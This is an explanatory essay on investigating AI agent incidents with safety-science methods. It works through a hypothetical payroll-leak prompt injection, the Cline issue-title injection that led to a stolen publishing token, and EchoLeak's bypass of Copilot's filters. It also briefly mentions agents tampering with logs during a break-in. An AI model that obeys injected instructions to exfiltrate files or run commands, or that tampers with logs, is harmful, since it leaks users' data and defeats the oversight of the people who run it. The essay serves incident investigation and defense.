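The NCSC's argument adds some support to the claim that nobody can prevent every mistake. It builds on an old problem in computer security called the "confused deputy". A deputy is a program that uses its own authority to act on other people's requests. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so it had permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user who had no right to alter those records named the billing file as the destination for some debugging output, the compiler overwrote the file.

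The compiler did not distinguish its own authority from the user's, so it used its permission to write to the directory to carry out a request from a user who lacked that permission. Programmers can fix this by requiring the user to pass permission for a file along with the file's name. The compiler can then write the user's output only where the user could have written it.

The payroll leak has the same structure, since the stranger could not open the payroll folder and the assistant could. But the repair depends on a program keeping track of who made which request, and a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. For this reason, David C argues in the NCSC's December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that engineers can fix a classic confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so its deployers have to reduce the likelihood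 and impact of confusion instead of expecting to eliminate it.

David C recommends judging the impact by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the payroll case, that means a stranger could search the company's files and send mail from an employee's account, which no employer would knowingly agree to. He adds that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job if an organization cannot tolerate the risk that remains after it has taken precautions.

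His doubt that a complete fix will ever exist is an engineer's judgment about current models, but the system approach requires only the weaker claim that the model a deployer is using now will sometimes fail. He also points out that SQL injection became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. That is encouraging for the system approach, although prompt injection has no equivalent fix to build into the defaults.

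### Where the search should stop

Each condition that contributed to the leak has earlier causes. The employer connected the payroll folder, perhaps because the product suggested it. The product may have suggested it because the vendor wanted a demonstration as impressive as its rivals'. An investigator can keep tracing causes back this way until they attribute the leak to the state of the software industry.

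Reason himself came to worry about this. In 1997 he wrote that the pendulum "may have swung too far" toward causes remote from the accident, as Larouzee and Le Coze recall. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, report five complaints about remote factors from talks he gave in 2003:

- They explain no accident in particular.
- Managers of the system mostly cannot control them.
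- Many other systems share them.
- A longer inquiry will always find more of them.
- They are present on normal days too, so they do not distinguish an accident from its absence.

Young and colleagues think that investigators of a 1999 accident in Bangkok made this mistake. A Boeing 747 with 410 people on board ran off the end of a flooded runway, but no one was seriously injured. Just before touchdown, the captain had told the first officer, who was flying, to abort the landing. About four seconds later, the captain pulled back the thrust levers without announcing it or taking control. The official report found deficiencies in the company's procedures and training for wet runways. Young and colleagues argue that the captain's act set off the accident and that the investigators should have concentrated on explaining that act.

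They are right that the act needed a better explanation. But they also write that if the act was irrational, the latent failures are all irrelevant, which does not follow. Better training for flooded runways might have helped the crew stop in time even after the same act. They guess that the captain was tired and under stress, and an airline can take steps to reduce pilot fatigue.

Most of Reason's complaints don't apply to the payroll permissions. The permissions explain this leak in particular, an administrator can remove them in minutes, and a short inquiry is enough to find them. Other companies may have granted the same permissions, but each can remove its own. Only the last complaint applies, because the permissions were also in place on days when nothing went wrong. They therefore cannot explain why the leak happened that morning, but this matters little for prevention. By contrast,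 all five complaints apply to competitive pressure in the software industry.

Investigators have some rules for deciding where to stop looking for causes. Hopkins accepts that an accident depends on infinitely many things. An injured worker, for example, would not have been hurt if they had stayed at home that day. He therefore keeps only the causes that somebody can control. CAST starts with the physical process and adds a further controller only when it is needed to explain an inadequate control already on the list. By these rules, the payroll investigation should include the tool maker, because its design explains why the file left without approval and it could change that design, but should not include the vendor's rivals.

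The rules leave room for judgment because investigators differ in what they can control. An employer cannot change the default settings of every mail assistant on the market, but a regulator might be able to, so the two could end their investigations at different points and both be right.

### Accidents with an adversary

Reason developed his model for accidents, but attackers deliberately try to line up the holes, which makes layered defenses weaker than the odds for a single attack suggest. Suppose a company has three layers that each independently miss one attack in ten. A single attack then has a one in a thousand chance of getting through. But if an attacker sends a thousand messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

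The layers may not be independent either. If the company screens its mail with a second language model, wording that gets past one model may well get past the other. Leveson describes the same problem at the chemical plant in Bhopal, where the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation at once in 1984. Management and engineering decisions had affected all of them together, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would have wrongly made this seem nearly impossible. Hopkins replies that barriers often depend on one another and that this is not the fault of Reason's model. That is fair, but the model's picture of barriers as separate slices makes it easy to assume they are independent.

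Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from safety science*, answer the objection more directly. They consider the usual distinction between security (deliberate events) and safety (accidental ones) of little use in practice, because successful attacks so often combine an attacker's deliberate act with unintended lapses inside the organization. The payroll leak fits this description because it involved both a message the attacker had planned and permissions that nobody had.

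Ebert and colleagues also find that cybersecurity is repeating old debates. Security managers who call staff the "weakest link" resemble the industrial managers of the 1910s, who saw workers as a problem to control through rules and penalties. They warn that "what you look for is what you find", so a search for a technical root cause will probably end in a technical fix. They make a good case that the two fields face similar problems, but their paper is a review of ideas and doesn't test whether systems-based investigations lead to fewer breaches.

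One approach they list is STPA-Sec, William Young and Leveson's extension of STPA to security. Analysts start with the losses the organization cannot accept, rather than a list of known attackers and techniques. They draw the control structure, identify the control actions that could lead to those losses, and work out how each could happen, now including deliberate causes.

For the payroll assistant, the unacceptable loss is salary data reaching an outsider. The dangerous control action is sending a file to an external address. The agent might do this because an employee's request was ambiguous, a tool returned the wrong address, or an attacker planted an instruction. A control on outgoing files would help in all three cases, and the analysts wouldn't have to predict how an attacker will phrase the instruction.

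Unlike a flooded runway, an attacker can adapt to the changes made after an analysis. If the employer blocks outgoing mail, the attacker may look for another tool that can send data out, so the employer has to repeat the analysis whenever it gives the assistant a new tool.

### When "the system failed" explains nothing

"System failure" can be as empty as "human error". Read and colleagues, who favor the system approach, acknowledge that systems only function, and that people call an outcome a failure when it does not meet their purposes and expectations. In the payroll leak, each tool worked, and the outcome met the attacker's purposes. A finding of system failure therefore needs a stated standard, as a finding of error does.

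A finding of system failure also has to identify something people can change. Leveson describes a checklist from the 1970s, the Management Oversight Risk Tree, with hundreds of questions for investigators. One is whether top executives displayed concern for safety through vigorous personal action. The questions are general enough to use after any accident, which she thinks also limits their value. The same problem arises with HFACS when an investigator writes "inadequate supervision" in the third row of the table and adds no detail.

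People who regularly use a system model may still disagree about what it means. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who felt comfortable with the Swiss cheese model. Most understood that a slice represented a barrier and a hole represented a failure. But only half read the arrow through the holes as a path toward an accident, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer.

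A useful finding includes a condition, who could have changed it, and how the change would have interrupted the events. "The company lacked a mature security culture" includes none of these. A better finding is that the mail tool sent a file to an outside address without approval, and that the administrator could have switched approval on. Other people can check whether the setting existed and whether it would have stopped the message. Whether the administrator deserves blame for leaving approval off is a separate question.

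A finding about the agent can meet the same standard. For example, "This version of the model obeyed a passage that the newer version refuses, and the employer had postponed the update" identifies a condition, a person who could have changed it and the likely effect of changing it. This is more useful than a report that only blames "the system".

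## One incident analyzed both ways: the Cline package compromise of February 2026

In February 2026 an outsider published an altered version of the Cline coding assistant under the company's name. Cline wrote a post-mortem, a researcher who had warned the company published the correspondence, and others recovered deleted posts from public archives. Some of the most useful evidence is missing, but these documents are enough to draft both kinds of finding and test them. Findings about the payroll leak could not be tested against evidence because it is fictional.

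### What Cline had set up

Programmers install Cline as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line program. The company keeps the source code in a repository, a project folder with its full history, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an "issue" there, a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature.

On December 21, 2025, Cline put an AI agent in charge of the first response to new issues. The agent ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A file called a workflow lists the jobs to run when something happens in the repository, such as a new issue, and GitHub runs them on a usually temporary machine called a runner (Microsoft, 2026).

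The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the company's ready-made component for running Claude in workflows. By default, the component responds only to people who are allowed to change the project's code. Cline opened it to every account holder because the agent had to sort issues filed by strangers. Cline also gave the agent a shell, so it could run commands on the runner. The title of each issue became part of the agent's instructions.

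Another workflow in the same repository published a trial version of Cline every night. To save time, it took third-party components from a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps between jobs. The issue-sorting workflow had access to the same cache. The nightly workflow also held Cline's publishing tokens, which are long strings that work like passwords. One of them let its holder publish the command-line program on npm, the public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages.

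### From December to February

In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes how he found a weakness in this arrangement and tried to report it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the company's own dates. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) investigated the January attack by searching GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) gives the time when the security company StepSecurity noticed the altered package.

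| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent. |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the weakness through GitHub's private channel and by email. |
| January 2 | Khan's test issues are visible on a public copy of Cline's repository. |
| January 8 and 18 | Khan writes to a Cline developer, then to the chief executive. Neither replies. |
| January 28 (UTC) | An unknown account opens an issue with an injected title in Cline's real repository. About five minutes later it closes the issue and changes the title to "user error". |
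| January 31 to February 3 | Some of Cline's nightly jobs fail in an unusual way. |
| February 7 | Khan writes again and receives only a ticket number. |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and begins replacing its credentials, but it deletes the wrong npm token. |
| February 10 | An anonymous correspondent tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials. Khan forwards this to Cline. |
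| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials. |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific | Somebody uses the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 on npm. |
| 3:40 a.m. | StepSecurity's monitoring system flags the release. |
| 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0. Seven minutes later it marks 2.3.0 as deprecated. It also revokes the token. |

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added instruction. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent they had not asked for. Likhith puts downloads at about 4,000. This is plausible, because *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,600 every eight hours. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated build systems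 also download packages. The attack did not reach Cline's editor extensions, which have millions of installs.

Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), has a severity rating of "low". Plate agrees and compares the attack to a prank. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to find on a machine because its background service can run commands and survives a restart, but Plate says the altered package never started that service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Bargury disputes the rating and puts the severity "as high as it gets". That assessment fits the attacker's access, which was enough to publish malware, but the damage was small.

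### How the token probably got out

According to Khan, an issue title led the agent to run an outsider's commands, which tampered with the shared cache. The nightly workflow then loaded the tampered files, which exposed its tokens, and somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0.

Only the use of the token is certain, because Cline has confirmed which token was used. Cline describes the earlier steps only as things an attacker "could" have done.

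The evidence for the earlier events is still fairly good. GH Archive preserved the title of the January 28 issue, and Bargury found that it copied one of Khan's tests. No public document shows how the agent responded, but the same model complied every time in Khan's tests on his copy of the repository. The failed nightly jobs also had a symptom that Khan recognized as typical of a cache-tampering tool he had published. He wrote at the time that he could not tell whether the intruder had come in through the agent, though it was the most obvious path.

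The attacker apparently got the idea from Khan's public test copy, not from his February 9 article, which appeared twelve days after the malicious issue. *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes Khan as saying that a "different actor" found his test in the copy and used it against Cline. He had used a copy to avoid experimenting on Cline itself, but anyone following his activity could see a working attack there.

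### The agent-error report

An investigator who takes the person approach might file this:

> On January 28, the issue-sorting agent read an issue title that contained an outsider's instructions. It followed them and ran commands that led to the theft of Cline's publishing credentials. The theft happened because the model obeyed the title. The recommendation is to harden the model against prompt injection or replace it.

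This is probably right about the agent's conduct. Sorting an issue does not require running a stranger's commands, so the agent departed from its task.

The recommendation is harder to defend, because Cline had not chosen a weak model. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* presents Opus 4.5 as a new standard in robustness, but calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem". The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with a hundred. Competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92 percent. An adviser would have had trouble naming a more resistant model for Cline to switch to in December 2025.

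Khan's tests succeeded far more often than 4.7 percent of the time, although he does not say how many he ran. This may be because Cline's workflow inserted the title directly into the agent's instructions, mixing the stranger's words with the deployer's. If so, the workflow's design partly caused the model's mistake.

Results from similar workflows vary. *GitInject* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents in GitHub, with five runs for each combination of attack and model. In one issue-sorting workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 never revealed the workflow's GitHub token in response to issue text written to extract it. In another workflow, the older GPT-4o-mini also did not reveal its token, but an attack meant to gather information about the system succeeded in all five runs. These tests placed the injected text in the body of an issue instead of the title, so they do not establish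 what another model would have done at Cline.

Models have become harder to manipulate since then. The Decoder reports that in a later Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. A model that resistant might well have ignored the issue title. But an attacker can open one GitHub issue after another, and the account behind the January attack opened several more over the next three days. The problem also extends beyond Anthropic's models. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a similar exploit chain that began with an issue-labeling agent for OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

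The recommendation also has a timing problem. Cline removed the agent on February 9, eight days before the altered package appeared. Deleting the right token would still have helped after the removal, but using a better model could not have.

### The system report

The system finding is longer because more people and more decisions come into it:

> Cline let any GitHub user supply text to an agent that could run commands, and the agent shared a cache with the release process, which held a long-lived token that could publish official versions. Cline left a report of the weakness unanswered for 39 days. It then deleted the wrong token and, after a warning that its credentials still worked, did not test whether the right one had been disabled. The recommended fixes are to remove the agent's shell access, separate the agent from the release process, and repair the handling of reports and credentials.

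The agent's task was to read and respond to issues. Khan recommended limiting it to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. In its post-mortem, Cline reached much the same view, writing that its setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The reason the setup seemed acceptable in December is less obvious. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), the documentation for the component, already labeled the open-to-everyone setting "RISKY" and reserved it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions". Cline had limited the agent's GitHub permissions so that it could read code and edit issues but not change code. Someone who compared the workflow with the documentation could have concluded that it complied, though this is an inference from the settings, since Cline has not explained its reasoning.

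Anthropic's example may also have made the setting look normal. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that the official sample workflow for sorting issues used the same setting and that many projects had inherited it. He reported this to Anthropic on January 17. Anthropic later made several changes, including removing secrets from the environment where the agent's commands run. Microsoft says the component now also isolates those commands automatically if outsiders can trigger the workflow. Neither source establishes whether these changes would have protected Cline's cache.

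The cache connected a job with few permissions to one with many. GitHub lets any workflow read and write the cache even if its file never mentions caching, which Khan calls "often misunderstood". He also points out that tampering became much easier when GitHub changed its rules for clearing full caches in November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent. Cline could not change GitHub's design, but it could have built its releases without the cache, which would have added a few minutes to each build.

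The nightly token gave more access than nightly releases needed. npm ties this kind of token to a package, and Cline used one package for both nightly and official versions, so the token could publish either. Cline told Khan that official releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the token could bypass that process. If nightly versions had been in a separate package, the stolen token could have affected only people who had chosen to test them.

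Cline's best chance to prevent the attack was Khan's first report, which came 27 days before the malicious issue appeared. When Cline finally acted, it removed the agent in only half an hour. The company had already received a written description of the weakness, so hindsight has little to do with this failure, although it does make the cache problem look more obvious than it was.

On February 9 Cline checked its work against an npm page that lists an organization's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not cover the old token at issue. The lights on Leveson's relief valve misled its operators in a similar way. Unlike those operators, Cline received a second signal, the anonymous message that Khan forwarded, and could then have tested the old token. Instead it replied that all earlier tokens were invalid, and later conceded to Khan that it "should have investigated that more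 carefully".

Detection was also late. Khan noticed the failed nightly jobs in public records, but Cline has not said whether anyone there investigated them before February 9. StepSecurity's system flagged version 2.3.0 after 14 minutes because the release came from a user account and lacked the usual proof of origin. Withdrawing it then would have limited downloads to about 120, assuming they arrived at a steady rate. However, it was 3:40 a.m. in California, and Likhith does not say whether StepSecurity alerted Cline immediately.

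In the table below, "documented" means Cline has confirmed the link between the condition and the harm. "Inferred" means the judgment depends on Khan's explanation of the theft or on reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. For every condition, who controlled it and what Cline changed are documented.

| Condition | Who controlled it | Would changing it alone have helped? | What Cline changed |
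|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed injected text | Anthropic, as developer; Cline chose the model | Reduced the chance of theft (inferred) | Removed the agent |
| Sorting agent had a shell | Cline | Stopped this route (inferred) | Any future automation will be read-only, without a shell |
| Any account could trigger the agent | Cline; Anthropic supplied the setting and the example | Stopped this route, but the agent could not have sorted strangers' issues (inferred) | Removed the workflow |
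| Release job used the shared cache | GitHub designed the cache; Cline chose to use it | Stopped this route to the tokens (inferred) | No caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials |
| Long-lived token could publish official versions | Cline, within npm's rules | Stopped the release if npm had refused such tokens; a separate nightly package would have reduced the harm (inferred) | No long-lived npm tokens |
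| Khan tested on a public copy | Khan | Perhaps delayed the attack (inferred) | Outside Cline's control |
| Report went unanswered | Cline | Stopped the theft if Cline had acted before January 28 (inferred) | Is setting up a formal process with deadlines |
| Wrong token deleted | Cline; npm designed the page Cline relied on | Stopped the February 17 release (documented) | Staff must test the credential itself |
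| Altered package stayed up for eight hours | Cline | Reduced the number of downloads (inferred) | Releases carry proof of origin; Cline announced no alarm for unusual ones |

Several of these changes would each have been enough on their own, as the Swiss cheese model predicts, but some would have protected Cline better than others against the next attack. Deleting the right token would have stopped this release, but if Cline had kept the agent, the shell and the cache would have remained in place. Removing the shell would have closed the route however the title was worded. A more resistant model would only have made the theft less likely, and Cline could choose a model but not retrain one.

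### Which causes Cline and Khan put first

Both accounts start with how Cline set up the agent, not with the model. Cline's explanation of how the attack happened begins with its decision in December to combine open access with a shell, then turns to the cache, the unanswered report and the token. Khan begins with the agent's broad privileges. He mentions that Claude "happily executed" his test, but his recommendations to Cline cover only the agent's tools, the cache and separate packages for nightly releases. Cline adopted the first two, and got rid of long-lived npm tokens instead of moving its nightly releases to a separate package.

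The two accounts differ more on the organization's role. Khan lists each unanswered message by date and ends by telling startups like Cline to improve how they handle vulnerability reports. In its post-mortem, Cline admits in one sentence that nobody addressed Khan's report before he went public, but it leaves out the February 10 warning and the mistaken assurance that followed. Cline was franker in its emails to Khan, where it called its response time "unacceptable" and told him "You were right" about the credentials.

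Each side also had something to protect. Cline needed its users to trust the next release, and much of its post-mortem covers what the attack did not affect. Khan had published a tool that the attacker may have used and the test that the attacker copied. He disclosed both facts but did not list them among the causes in his conclusion.

Khan's version is the better guide to prevention in one respect. It includes the February 10 warning, which shows that Cline needed both a better web page and someone to take an outsider's doubts seriously. A reader of the post-mortem alone would learn that Cline deleted the wrong token because a web page misled it, and might conclude that a better page would have been enough.

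Public databases do not identify a single cause. The title of *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database refers to an unknown actor. The entry lists Anthropic as an alleged developer and Cline as both an alleged deployer and a harmed party.

### What the public record lacks

The most important missing record is the agent's log from January 28. Anthropic's component hides the full output by default because anyone can read the logs of a public repository and the output may contain passwords or tokens. Outsiders therefore cannot see what the model received or which commands it requested, and they cannot replay the run. Cline has not said whether it kept a copy.

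The attacker's script is missing too. Bargury reports that he could not recover the deleted files, although a list in the same report marks one of them as recovered. No public document shows when the token left Cline's systems, or why its holder waited until February 17.

It is also uncertain whether one person did everything. Bargury is highly confident that a single account was behind both the January issue and the altered package, and thinks its owner was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. *Claude Code transcript* (2026), which records the preparation of his report, includes a draft that leaves open whether a third person obtained the stolen tokens and published the package. Khan only presumes that the person who exploited the weakness also published the package.

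Bargury's report needs some care because he produced it with Raptor, an AI investigation tool. An early version, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, says the tool identified the account and the issue within five minutes. It calls the issue the "confirmed" point of entry and dates Khan's article two days too early. The later report corrects that date but places Cline's advisory six hours before the release it was about. The archived records of the January issue are more reliable than either version's account of events.

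The sources also disagree about how Cline published its packages before the attack. With trusted publishing, npm accepts a release from one specific workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a token. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases used this method. But Cline lists using it exclusively among the changes it made after the attack, and in a February 11 email to Khan, it attributed the earlier npm versions to "authorized Cline org accounts". Plate shows one trusted release, a nightly version that came out about 50 minutes after the altered package, judging by what appears to be a timestamp in its version number.

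How much Cline could reasonably have done before February 17 depends partly on whether trusted publishing was already running. If it was, Cline only had to switch off the older method, as npm's documentation strongly recommends, and the stolen token it had failed to delete would have been useless for publishing. If it wasn't, Cline would first have had to change its release process.

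## How to test which explanation fits

Most judgments about which changes would have protected Cline are inferences, because nobody outside the company can rerun its issue-sorting agent on the original input. But an investigator with good records can list the possible causes, check which ones the records support, and then rerun the agent with one thing changed to see whether the harm still happens.

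### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to list possible causes. It adapts methods from human-factors research, such as HFACS, and sorts causes into three kinds.

- **System factors** stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and methods, the standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's input and passes its requests to tools.
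- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use. They include how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it came across, injected text included.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may overlook an input (observation), misjudge what the input means for the task (understanding), choose badly among possible actions (decision-making), or carry out the chosen action badly (execution).

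The payroll assistant carried out its plan correctly. It made an error of understanding if it mistook the stranger's passage for a legitimate instruction, or an error of decision-making if it recognized that the passage came from a stranger and complied anyway.

Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the harm but hold that the other two kinds of factor produce them. This follows because a model's output depends on its parameters, the text it receives, and some randomness in the choice of each token. Training fixed the parameters, while the scaffolding, the tools and the task determined the text. A report that ends with "the agent misunderstood the email" therefore does not identify anything a person could change. Ezell and colleagues use the four cognitive errors to suggest hypotheses, without assuming that agents think like people.

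Ezell and colleagues use "system" more narrowly than the system approach does. They mean the AI system, so a weakness in the model's training counts as a system factor, although an investigator who blames the agent would usually mention it too. System factors can also be hard to separate from context factors. Cline's workflow put the title of each issue into the agent's instructions, and an investigator could record this as a flaw in the scaffolding or as hostile information in the context. Ezell and colleagues would choose the category that best helps someone find a fix.

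### What the public could learn about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and files. A single outside email could lead Copilot to pass internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), researchers at Aim Labs found the vulnerability in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak was a hazard rather than an incident that did harm.

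According to Reddy and Gujral, the researchers got past several defenses in the same attack: a classifier that screened for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that limited which sites the display could load content from.

From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's scaffolding had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, though the scaffolding's design was not public. They could also tell that an attacker was able to put a request into an inbox that Copilot read, but not which emails would have worked. They could not tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden command from the user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway.

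The explanations probably call for different fixes. Clearer labels on outside text might help a model that mistakes a stranger's instructions for its user's, but would do little for one that recognizes them as a stranger's and follows them anyway. To decide between the explanations, Ezell and colleagues wanted logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs, along with the model's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working toward an action. They also wanted documentation of Microsoft's injection defenses and later patch. Without these records, outsiders also could not judge whether the patch was adequate.

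### What to preserve

An investigator needs the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with timestamps. Ezell and colleagues also list the exact version of the model and its software, settings such as temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post about investigating model behavior, gives the full message history and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum.

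In the payroll case, the employer should keep both the stranger's message as the software passed it to the model and the copy in the employee's mailbox. The two can differ on the point that matters, whether anything marked the white text as hidden.

The employer may not hold all of these records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar weakness in a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. The agent sent its outgoing requests from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own monitoring could have missed the theft.

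Records may also be gone by the time someone investigates. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. An employer who learned of the payroll leak two months later might have nothing to replay. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that developers and deployers extend when an incident needs investigating, and longer storage for agents in riskier roles. A complete log of the payroll assistant would contain payroll data, though, so it would need protection too.

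The agent should not be able to write to its own logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to tamper with logs.

### Replaying the run

An investigator can roughly replay an incident by restoring the agent's input at a chosen step, letting it continue, and watching what it does the second time. This isn't possible with a pilot after a crash, because nobody can put the pilot back in the cockpit with no memory of it.

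Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that when language models were asked to read a transcript and name the step that caused a failure, the best ones were right only about 14 percent of the time on one benchmark. In Shah's example, a customer's message manipulates a support agent into issuing a refund. The agent settled on the refund one step before issuing it, but a reader may blame the step that issued the money.

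For the payroll leak, a replay would go as follows.

1. Preserve the inputs, versions and settings, and replace the real tools with stand-ins that return the recorded results. Otherwise the replay might mail the file out again.
2. Run the agent many times with nothing changed. This establishes how often it leaks the file under the original conditions.
3. Remove the stranger's passage and leave everything else alone. If the agent still sends the file, it was not manipulated.
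4. Put the passage back and take away a permission.
5. Restore the permission and swap the model.

The comparison in each case is with the unchanged replays, not with the single run that did the damage.

The second step requires many runs because an attack may work only some of the time. The attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI published worked in 50 percent of tests, so an investigator who replayed it once would have had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might have closed the case as impossible to reproduce. Rewriting the standing instructions first and then replaying once would be a worse mistake, because a clean run would look like a successful repair even though half of all runs were clean before the change.

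With this attack, five clean runs in a row would happen by luck only about 3 percent of the time, so they would be real evidence. Rarer failures require more runs. If an attack works one time in twenty, twenty clean runs in a row will happen by luck about 36 percent of the time, and an investigator needs 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

Tests need to be repeated even when the settings are fixed. Shah notes that models on shared servers can give different outputs at temperature zero because of rounding and the way servers group requests. He therefore reports each result as a proportion with an uncertainty range.

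Investigators also have to check that they have restored the right situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a model, and with tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one from a copy, and compared what followed with the original run. When tools failed 5 percent of the time, 9 of the 24 replays diverged from the original, and at 20 percent, 20 did. Replays of the same copy always matched each other, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed the problem. The copies had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, all 24 replays matched the original. The final grade was the same in every case, but divergence might change the outcome with a model that reacts to each tool result.

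Replay can also test a diagnosis. *ReplayRCA* (2026) requires each diagnosis of a failed run to name one step and a different action to take there. The testers reset the environment to just before that step, execute the new action, and let the agent continue on its own. They repeat this several times and score the diagnosis by the share of replays in which the agent completes its task.

### An invented example

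Suppose the employer replays the payroll leak 50 times under each of seven conditions. The figures below are invented. The ranges are 95 percent Wilson intervals, the kind Shah uses, which show roughly how far the true rate could be from the observed one.

| Change to the run | Agent requested the send | Range | File would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 of 50 | 48–74% | 31 of 50 |
| Stranger's passage removed | 0 of 50 | 0–7% | 0 of 50 |
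| Passage kept, but marked as hidden text | 12 of 50 | 14–37% | 12 of 50 |
| No permission to mail outside addresses | 29 of 50 | 44–71% | 0 of 50 |
| Model B instead of model A | 26 of 50 | 39–65% | 26 of 50 |
| Model C instead of model A | 34 of 50 | 54–79% | 34 of 50 |
| Model D instead of model A | 3 of 50 | 2–16% | 3 of 50 |

The first row shows that the leak was not a freak event, although the same email would have had no effect on many other occasions. The second row confirms manipulation. The agent might still sometimes send the file unprompted, since the true rate could be as high as 7 percent even after fifty runs without a leak, but the difference between the two rows is far too large to be luck.

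The third row tests a latent condition. The mail software had stripped out the formatting, and restoring it cut the agent's compliance by more than half. The ranges do not overlap, so the employer has good reason to list the software's behavior among the causes.

Without the permission, the agent behaved about the same, since the difference between 29 and 31 is well within chance, but no files were sent. The employer could have predicted that without a replay, because the software refuses every request to send one. The runs are still useful for checking whether the agent finds another way to send the file and whether it still produces the summary the employee asked for. If it still produces the summary, the permission was unnecessary for this task.

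The employer can also start the replay later. Suppose the agent sends the payroll file in 49 of 50 runs that start just after it has requested the file. Shah looks for the last step at which letting the agent decide again still changes the outcome, and in this example that step comes before the agent sends the file. After that step, only a control outside the model could have stopped the file. Shah has tested this method on artificial cases with known answers, but not on real incidents.

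The counts show the employer how much each change would have helped. Removing the stranger's passage or the permission prevented the leak in all 50 runs, and switching to model D prevented it in 47. Switching to model B or C made no clear difference.

### Substituting another model

Safety investigators use a substitution test to decide whether an error was due more to the person or to the situation. They ask whether a comparable, competent person in the same position, with the same information, would have done the same. If so, there is little point in singling out the individual. The test depends on imagination, and the colleagues whom investigators consult usually know the outcome, so hindsight can distort their answers.

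An investigator can actually replace the model involved in an incident with other models, which have no information about the outcome. If most current models fail, the finding should be about the system's design, because an employer who had picked a different model would probably have had the same leak. If only one fails, the findings should include that model's training or the decision to use it.

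In the invented example, three of the four models send the file about half the time or more, so the main finding concerns the permission and the mail software. Model D's lower rate is also a reason for the employer to switch to it, but a patient attacker would still get a message past it. If models B, C and D had sent the file in only one, zero and three runs, the report should describe model A as unusually weak but still mention the permission.

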